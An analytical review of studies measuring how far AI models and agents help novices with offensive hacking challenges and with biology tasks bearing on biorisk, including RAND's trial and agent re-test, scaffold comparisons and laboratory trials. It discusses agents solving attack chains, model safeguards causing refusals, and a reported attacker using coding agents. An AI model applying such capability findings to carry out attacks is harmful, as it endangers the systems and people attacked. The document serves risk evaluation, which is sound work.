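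Random assignment avoids a problem with an earlier study at Meta, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). In that study, 62 employees worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Anyone who did better in the second hour might have benefited from the model or simply from practice. In RAND's trial, both groups had the same chance to practise.

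Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The differences in chain completion rates were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

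A trial of this size could easily produce an 18-point gain by chance. If RAND had split its participants evenly by skill tier and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. Suppose 20% of the novices without AI finished the chain and 38% of those with AI did. The margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points either way, so the true gain could be zero or nearly 40 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still, because under similar assumptions the 13-point difference between their gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The trial is therefore poor evidence either that AI helps novices more than technical participants or that it doesn't help novices at all.

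The speed comparison has a different problem, because it includes only people who finished. Suppose three people would take 2, 6 and 10 hours without AI, and AI halves everyone's time. With an eight-hour limit, only the first two finish without AI, in an average of 4 hours. All three finish with AI, in an average of 3 hours. The measured speed-up is about 1.3 rather than 2, because only the average with AI includes the slowest person.

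Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI got people started by giving them basic skills, motivation or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would have helped throughout the chain.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a computer science student who had never tried hacking spent almost a year working through practice challenges with an agent framework. The student found it most useful for providing an overview, structure and guidance at the start. This is only one person's experience, with no control, and the student co-wrote the paper.

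Helping novices through the first stage may add little to the number who complete the whole chain. Suppose that without AI, 40 of 100 novices pass the first stage and 20 of those complete the chain. With AI, 80 pass the first stage. If the additional 40 were as capable as the others, 40 people would finish. But they needed help with the first stage, so they may be less capable. If only one in ten of them finishes, the total rises from 20 to just 24, even though twice as many people passed the first stage. This is why Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the tasks that hold attackers back, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. They also advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

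Safeguards affected the results too. Half the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the models with their safeguards, but an inability argument has to hold even without them, so weak uplift in this trial would not be enough to support one.

### The re-test

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's re-test of the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs and read the results. RAND used it with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model fees for all of them came to less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. A person occasionally had to deal with a process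 that had stopped responding.

The re-test shows that, for these challenges, the argument that the harder chains are out of reach for novices no longer holds. This is true whether the new model or the new software made the difference, because both were available to the public. The argument might have been reasonable based on the trial alone, since almost nobody had completed those chains in eight hours even with a leading chat model.

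Sperisen and colleagues go further and conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is plausible, but no novices took part in the re-test, so it did not measure uplift. The researchers who supervised the agent presumably knew what a working solution looked like. A novice might not recognise that a process had stalled, or might interrupt one that was working. These obstacles seem much smaller than those in the original trial, but a trial with novices would show how often they matter.

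One of the models also built on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents might similarly exploit real systems whose owners have not fully repaired them after an earlier attack. Testers also have a reason to reset the target before every run, because otherwise a later model's time and cost partly reflect an earlier model's work.

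### Separating the model from the scaffold

Between the trial and the re-test, RAND changed the model, the software around it and the person's role, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the agent software alone. To separate the effect of the model from that of the software, RAND would need results it has not reported, for the trial's model with the agent software and for the re-test's model without it.

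| | Person with a chat model | Agent with minimal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2025 | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not reported |
| Models of 2026 | Not reported | Every challenge solved |

The missing results could take four simple forms, all compatible with what RAND observed. If neither missing combination solves the harder chains, both changes were necessary. If only the older models in an agent succeed, the agent software was enough. If only people chatting with the newer models succeed, the better model was enough. If both combinations succeed, either change was enough by itself. Real results would probably fall somewhere between these four.

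The answer affects how best to reduce the risk. If the agent software was enough, models released in 2025 can now do more than their original tests suggested, and developers cannot recall the open-weight ones. If the task requires a newer model, safeguards on new models would reduce the risk more. And if people can do the task by chatting with a newer model, restricting agents' tools would achieve little.

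A good comparison would hold everything but the harness constant. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks by keeping the tasks, the exact model version, the amount of text the model can take in and the time limit the same. It then separates the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them and differences between repeated runs. The interaction matters because a harness might help one model far more than another. Repeated runs are needed to estimate how often an agent will solve a challenge, since a single success shows only that it can.

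The comparison should also control for how much computing each system uses, since an agent may use much more than a chat model that runs only when its user sends a message. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted the same two simulated attacks with different computing budgets. Each doubling of the budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

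Other comparisons between old and new systems have the same limitation as RAND's. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older version of a penetration-testing system, which relies on a human operator and uses the model Kimi K2.5, with a newer autonomous version that uses Claude Opus 4.8. It states that this comparison can show how capability changed but not why. To study causes, the researchers add or remove one feature, a kind of memory, within each version. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) likewise warns that mixing human-assisted and autonomous tests makes comparisons between systems unreliable.

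### Evidence about the missing combinations

The closest published experiment used different challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. The researchers gave participants a chat assistant with three Claude models, then ran the same models in four autonomous scaffolds. Each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, with a larger budget each time. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

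| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU's CTF agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's CTF agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Opus 4.1, which was also used in RAND's trial, solved eight challenges here in Claude Code and two in Cybench's agent, so the scaffold made a large difference to a model from 2025. The best combination would have come second among the human teams, running for about four hours and costing about $95. These results suggest that an agent with one of the trial's original models might have done considerably better than RAND's participants, but they don't show whether it would have completed RAND's harder chains.

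In the same table, switching from Cybench's agent to Claude Code added eight solved challenges with Sonnet 4.5 but only two with Haiku 3.5. Tang and colleagues conclude that a weak model limits what any scaffold can achieve. The pattern fits the view that scaffolds amplify the ability a model already has, at least on challenges that are still hard for the stronger model.

The consultancy Booz Allen also ran a test that changed the software while keeping the model fixed. Claude Sonnet 5 had ranked 15th of 18 models, scoring 13 against Claude Mythos's 80, before the testers paired it with additional software. Its result with that software undermined the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

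There is also good evidence that the models themselves improved quickly. Researchers often measure this by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured as the time a human expert needs for them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 for cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, with a fixed limit on how much text the models could process.

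RAND describes its trial as using the leading models of August 2025 and its re-test as showing what AI could do by April 2026. The two estimates imply that the length of tasks models could complete grew by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.3 over those eight months. That increase could turn near-certain failure into success if the harder chains were slightly too long for the older models. Both the model and the scaffold therefore probably contributed, but the available evidence doesn't show how much each did.

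### Whether the model or the person was missing a skill

When someone uses a chat model, the model suggests a step, and the person carries it out and reports the result. The attempt can fail because the advice was wrong or because the person did not follow it correctly. Let a be the chance that the model's advice at each step is right, and b the chance that the person carries it out and reports back correctly. If a chain has n steps, every error is fatal and the errors are independent, the chance of success is

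P = (a × b)^n.

Suppose a task has 30 steps, and each step succeeds only if the model and the person both get it right. If the model is right 98% of the time and the person 90%, they have about a 2% chance of completing the task. Swapping the two figures gives the same result, so a trial that recorded only completed tasks would not show whether the model or the person made more of the errors. But if software carries out the steps perfectly in the person's place, a model that is right 98% of the time completes the task 55% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time completes it only 4% of the time. In real attempts, people and agents can correct some of their errors, so these figures illustrate the difficulty and are not estimates for RAND's trial.

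Tang and colleagues' records suggest that the person was often the weaker part of the human-AI team. Before the competition, most participants said they preferred to understand the AI's commands before running them, but they typically ran them immediately and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought these users were essentially acting as an interface between the model and the computer. An agent can do that job faster and without copying errors.

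Other participants contributed much more. The most successful ones offered their own hypotheses and chose which results and error messages to show the model, giving it information it would not otherwise have had. People with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, and those with less in 27%. Of those who knew little about CTFs but had used AI extensively for security challenges, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. The groups were small and people rated their own experience, but some of RAND's novices probably lacked skill in working with a model as well as knowledge of cybersecurity.

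A person and an AI system often do worse together than the better of the two would alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which this was true on average. That is one reason to test the AI alone as well, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. RAND has now done so, but with newer models than it used in its test of people with AI.

A person can also supply what an agent lacks. The best agent in Tang and colleagues' study failed five of the 17 challenges. Its developers tried those five again, watching the agent and occasionally redirecting it or changing its working environment. Together they solved two more, which would have moved the agent from second place to first. In one case, the agent had used its whole budget trying to fix a problem with its environment before a person with relevant experience suggested a different approach.

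So who lacked a skill depends on the challenge. In RAND's re-test, the human still had to do a little, but apparently needed no knowledge of security. This suggests that carrying out the work had been a large part of the novices' difficulty. The re-test cannot show whether the models of 2025 were already giving good enough advice, and RAND would need to run those models in the agent to find out.

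### Practice systems without defenders

RAND's practice systems had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. Real organisations may monitor their networks, notice an intruder and respond. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that a test of attack alone leaves out any help AI may be giving defenders.

Defenders could change the results a great deal. Suppose each action on a network has a 1% chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack, independently of the others. An attacker who needs 20 actions has an 82% chance of going undetected, but one who needs 200 has a 13% chance. On a practice system without defenders, both would count as successful. An agent that tries many unsuccessful approaches may therefore look more capable in such a test than it would be against a well-monitored network.

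The caution matters less for systems that nobody monitors or repairs, because these are more like the practice systems. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many such systems now or will be able to very soon. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that at least one low-skilled attacker has already relied on coding agents to attack real companies.

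RAND recommends adding active defenders to future tests, although this would make the tests more complex and expensive, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. Using larger test systems without active defenders may not be enough for long. AISI reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

### Two other studies of who benefits

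RAND's estimates are weak evidence that chat models help novices more than technical people. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller experiment by Che, Poveda and colleagues, supports this. It tested whether AI-generated code helped 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. The researchers counted the steps participants completed, not only finished tasks. With the code, participants got 0.88 steps further on average than with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

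The group with the code completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 3.5% of the time. Che and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each task and combined the estimates, which gave a 59% chance that an assisted attempt would go further than an unassisted one. The confidence interval was 46% to 72%, so this was not statistically significant. The experiment provides reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but eight tasks are too few to show how widely it applies.

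Weaker participants gained the most. Among people who completed tasks in both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. Part of this gain could be *regression to the mean*. If the researchers ranked people by their unassisted results, some low scorers were unlucky and would probably have improved on their next attempt anyway.

The third study is much larger but has a weaker design. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a 72-hour CTF with 36 challenges in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. Teams chose whether to use agents, so the two groups may have differed in skill and commitment from the start. People who build an agent for a competition are probably more committed than many casual entrants.

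| Teams compared | Ratio of solve rates, AI to human-only | Ratio of speeds, AI to human-only |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% of each group | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% of each group | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage in solved challenges was largest when the weaker teams were included, but the advantage in speed was largest among the strongest teams. In a blog post of the same name, Hack The Box says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Compared with stronger teams, weaker teams therefore appear to have gained more in solved challenges and less in speed.

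The overall ratio of 3.2 also depends on the method. Hack The Box averaged the ratios for individual challenges, which gives great weight to challenges that few human-only teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams solve it 20% of the time, while the rates for another challenge are 2% and 0.25%. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, but AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges in total. More than half of the human-only teams had completed no challenges. When Hack The Box looked only at teams that had completed at least one, the solve rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

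The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could have made it faster but could not have raised its score. RAND had the opposite problem on its harder chains, which almost nobody finished.

A simple model shows how the same help can appear to favour different people. Let x be a person's skill minus the difficulty of the task, and let the chance of success be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose AI adds 1 point to everyone's skill, and technical people start 2 points above novices. In the figures below, novices are at x = 0 on the easy task and x = −4 on the hard one.

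| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy task | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| Technical person, easy task | 88% | 95% | 7 | 1.1 |
| Novice, hard task | 2% | 5% | 3 | 2.6 |
| Technical person, hard task | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |

AI improves everyone's skill by the same amount, but novices gain more percentage points on the easy task and technical people gain more on the hard one. Novices gain more on both tasks when gains are measured as ratios. RAND reported gains in percentage points on the easiest chain, while Hack The Box reported ratios across challenges of all levels, so the two sets of figures can't show who benefits more, even if both are accurate.

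Participants in the studies also received different kinds of help. Che and colleagues' participants received code, so novices did not have to write it. RAND's participants could ask a chat model questions but had to do the work themselves. Hack The Box's AI teams had to direct an agent and notice when it had stopped making progress, which may explain why the strongest teams gained so much speed. An agent that needs less supervision could reduce that advantage. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign novices and experts access to the same agent, using tasks that some people in each group can complete without it.

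## Novices with AI help on biology tasks done at a computer

RAND's trial could not show whether the chat models or the people using them had limited the results. A biology study published in February 2026 provides better evidence. Scale Labs, the research group of the AI data company Scale AI, ran it with SecureBio and researchers at the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. One group of novices could use several leading AI models and the internet, and another could use only the internet. The researchers also compared both groups with experts and with the models working alone.

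### The participants and the tasks

The study had 57 participants. Forty-seven had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the tasks that required programming. The other ten, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered the questions that required no programming. Some participants had experience testing or prompting models, so they may have been better at using AI than most novices.

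There were eight sets of tasks. Three of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, cover practical laboratory problems, and people answer by picking every correct option from a list. A fourth, LAB-Bench, is the source of the ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss. The rest included difficult exam questions, programming tasks and a long virology exercise in linked parts. People had up to 90 minutes for each question in the four named sets and up to 13 hours for the virology exercise. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

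### How much the models helped

Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, which is about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

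| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of three programming tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The programming task in the table had the largest gain of all. On another of the three, neither group scored anything.

The virology exercise was the exception, and the researchers think this is because they gave everyone the main scientific paper on the method. Participants only had to interpret the information, not find it. This fits the open-book result in *Deep Ignorance*, where giving a filtered model a source made up for most of what it didn't know. It suggests that much of the models' help on the other sets came from finding and condensing information. The evidence is thin because only about 15 people did the exercise and the researchers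 did not run a version without the paper.

Experts who could search the internet but had no models were scored on four of the sets, and novices with models beat them on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 41.3% against 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but 25.3% against 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. The first of these tests had 60 questions and the others had 40 each, with about two novices per question in each group, so the novices' scores have margins of error of roughly 8 to 11 points. The true margins are wider because the same few people gave many of the answers. Chance could therefore explain any one of these three differences between novices and experts, but it could not easily explain gains of 23 and 31 points over the novices who had only the internet.

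Expert scores also depend on which experts take part and how hard they try. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that experts' results on the same family of programming tasks varied a lot, probably because the experts differed in motivation, biological insight and coding ability. Models outpaced them most consistently at coding, so an expert may lose to a novice with a model because the expert is weaker at programming. The study also didn't test experts with models, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts when both have it.

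### When the model does better without the novice

On most of the sets with available data, the best single model working alone outscored the novices who were using models.

| Task set | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

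On the molecular biology questions, novices with models scored about half as high as a model alone. Many would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Part of the difference arises because the researchers could pick the best model after seeing the scores, while novices had to choose without knowing which was best.

The researchers treat Humanity's Last Exam as the main example of people with AI help outscoring the models alone. But they used only 18 questions from it, each answered by one participant. The novices' score of 27.8% is five right answers and the best model's 21.1% is equivalent to about four, so the difference of about one question is weak evidence that novices improve on a model.

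A person can lower a model's score by asking badly, or by failing to use a correct answer. Let s be the chance that the model gives the right answer during the conversation, k the chance that the person keeps it, and g the chance that the person gets the right answer when the model has not given it. The chance of a correct final answer is

P = s × k + (1 − s) × g.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of loss. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible. Some participants used one of three chat models, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only about 69%. Those participants named a relevant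 condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than in the group without models. With s at 0.69 and P at most 0.345, k was at most about 0.5, meaning that people kept no more than about half of the right suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those people supplied more later. The other loss was partly due to the models, which suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct. The people choosing among these suggestions had little medical knowledge. About 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

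Poorly written prompts probably hurt the biology novices less, because they could paste the whole question into the model. They still had to decide which answer to believe.

The earlier meta-analysis of 106 studies also found this pattern, and a larger one has now confirmed it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which a multiple-choice question gives them little chance to do. The analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the better results.

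### What the novices wrote about their work

The biology researchers used a language model to label 28 features of participants' written notes. Twenty-one were behaviours or feelings, such as checking a model's answer or expressing confusion. The other seven were measures of the text, such as its length.

In the group with models, 81% asked a model directly for an answer at least once, 83% checked information from a model, and 52% expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust. Checking is sensible, but a novice may misread a technical source and change a correct answer. When two models contradicted each other, one participant did outside research to settle the matter, which an expert could have done more reliably. Participants also noticed that models sometimes looked for a single best answer when several options were correct. Someone who didn't notice this could lose marks by wording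 the question badly.

The researchers suspect that novices trusted the models too little, because those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. But people may defer more when a question is easy and all the models agree, which would produce the same pattern. The catalogue does not record how often someone replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so it shows where people could have lost marks but not how many they lost.

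It is even weaker as an explanation of how the models helped. The researchers estimate that access to models raised the share of responses containing a major error correction by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 67), and they suggest this may account for much of the improvement. Yet only 17% of the group with models made such a correction. Their estimate gives each task set equal weight, which might explain part of the mismatch, but the effect is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion.

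The percentages also need care because they correspond to fractions of 77, although the study had only 57 participants, so some people probably count more than once. One widely repeated finding is that nearly 90% of participants had no difficulty with the models' safeguards. That figure matches 69 of 77, and it counts cases where the notes contained no sign of a struggle with safety filters. This is weaker evidence than 69 people reporting easy access, but the result still differs a lot from RAND's trial, where half the participants with AI met at least one refusal.

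### Effort, confidence and a mixture of models

The researchers paid participants by the hour and relied on them to make an honest effort. Participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. If novices without models gave up sooner because they found the work hopeless, some of the measured uplift reflects persistence rather than knowledge. That part of the uplift may be just as real, since a discouraged person in ordinary life would also stop, but a highly motivated person might not.

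Participants could switch between models whenever they liked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received about a third of the messages. The results therefore come from a changing mix of 2025 models and don't give an uplift figure for any one of them.

Novices were overconfident both with and without models. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. This overconfidence would matter more in a long project, where unnoticed errors carry into later steps.

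### Whether question sets measure real ability

Scale Labs concludes that risk depends heavily on how effectively people use a model, and not only on the model's capability. It wants risk assessments to include longer, interactive tasks as well as single questions. The four-group comparison supports this. It also means that novices' poor use of models is an unreliable safeguard, since practice or better software could improve it.

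Critics doubt that these tasks measure the right thing. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions for laboratory work have long been easy to find, but carrying them out is difficult and people learn to do it by practising under a mentor. On this view, a novice who scores well on written questions has gained only knowledge that was already easy to get. A laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gives this some support. In it, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is weakening the intellectual barriers faster than the physical ones.

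In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) think a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than LAB-Bench because it asks about practical know-how that is hard to find online, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. However, no multiple-choice test can measure hands-on skill.

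SecureBio helped run the study and created the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has a stake in this argument, but it concedes much of the criticism. Its paper *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that the link between test scores and real harm is poorly understood, and ranks large laboratory trials as stronger evidence. SecureBio defends the tests mainly on practical grounds. A set of questions costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model, while a good laboratory trial costs millions and may be out of date within months. SecureBio also argues that a low score can help rule out a capability, provided the testers got the model's best performance.

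Novices seldom improved on the best model, so the study gives some support for ruling out capabilities in this way when the user is a novice. It gives no support for doing so when the user is an expert.

Developers use these question sets in their own risk reports. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, and acknowledges that its tests do not cover every capability that could matter in practice. Other developers ask novices for written plans. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices spent five hours planning a hazardous laboratory project with either the developer's new model or Kimi K3. This comparison measures the new model's benefit over an existing model rather than over the internet. The report acknowledges that written plans do not measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials,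 and that nobody tested whether the plans would work.

Some of the older questions may also no longer be useful. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test items no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. SecureBio proposes using laboratory trials to find out which test questions are worth keeping. Researchers would record where a model's advice failed in the lab, then check whether a written question about the same problem would have predicted the failure.

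## Novices with AI help in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research organisation, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. It gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks by hand. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of the time. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Models made novices much more accurate in the study of tasks done at a computer, and researchers disagree about why so little of that advantage appeared in the laboratory.

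### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers gave them all four hours of training in using AI models.

The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training. Each task came with a goal and no instructions. Participants had to find a suitable procedure and choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as many times as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

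The researchers also barred human help. They blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the extra filters that normally block hazardous answers, so refusals were probably a smaller obstacle than in RAND's hacking trial.

The five tasks were, in order, a warm-up, three core tasks and a measurement task. The core tasks were a cell task, a design task that began with choices made at a computer, and a production task. Together they model a longer piece of work in virology, although all the materials were low-risk. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

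| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell task | 69% | 55% |
| Design task | 16% | 18% |
| Production task | 18% | 12% |
| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest, as a gap at least that large in favour of the AI group would occur about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. People with AI also completed that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

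Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI completed the cell task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. Leaving out people who attended less often can bias a comparison, but 64 people remained in each group, so there is no obvious sign that AI affected who stayed. The larger concern is that the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, which makes one significant result less convincing.

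### Why nine successes are too few

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. If two more people with AI had done so, their group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% against 6.6%.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%). It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds (a rise to about 17%). The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one.

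The main result also depends on how many people completed both of the harder core tasks, production and design. People had to pass the cell task before attempting production, so anyone who completed production needed only the design task to complete all the core tasks. With AI, about 14 people completed production and 12 completed design, but only four did both. Without AI, about nine completed production and 14 completed design, and five did both. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have done both. So people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at the other, as one would expect if some were more careful or learned faster. But the difference between four and five could easily be chance.

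The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success by about a quarter, and 2.62. The probability that AI helped is 86%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance but added it because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

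They also divided all the tasks except the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with AI did better on 21 of them, all but the final step of the design task. (Active Site's own summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 independent steps would be, because someone who never starts a task fails all of its steps, so a lead at the beginning can carry through to the end. The researchers' estimates for whole tasks avoid this problem. For each of the four tasks, they put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

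RAND's hacking trial found a similar pattern, with AI helping novices most at the start. Given more time, some of the novices who got further in the laboratory might have finished. On the design task, however, people with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

### Smaller laboratory studies

A task can also be too easy to show uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with the company's model Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for AI to help. The company took this as a hint that practical know-how might be less of an obstacle than many people thought. That inference is reasonable for basic procedures, but eight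 people are too few to support much more.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, attempted the same three-day procedure. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time.

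The number of successes after second attempts is unclear. The paper describes one additional success in each group, which would bring the totals to four with AI and two without, but it gives the totals as four and three. Experts also advised people who got stuck, so these totals are a poor guide to what novices could do without that help.

The pilot's observations may be more useful than its success rates. In an early version, participants used a model that could take in video and sound, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, points out that a confident mistake in a laboratory can waste hours of work, rather than just losing a mark as it would in a written test.

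Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even people who failed the previous segment. This would show which component each person lacked. In Active Site's trial, people who failed the cell task did not get to try the production task, so nobody knows how they would have done on it.

The UK AI Security Institute has also run laboratory studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute found novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that models helped more with troubleshooting than PhD-level experts did. Active Site's results are consistent with the finding about novices, because some of its participants with AI succeeded. But some participants without it also succeeded, and uplift depends on the difference between the two groups.

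### Tacit knowledge as the suspected missing component

An obvious explanation for the trial's result was that the novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice. The models had done better than experts on written questions about laboratory problems, but novices with access to them still failed, so perhaps the novices needed something that written advice could not provide.

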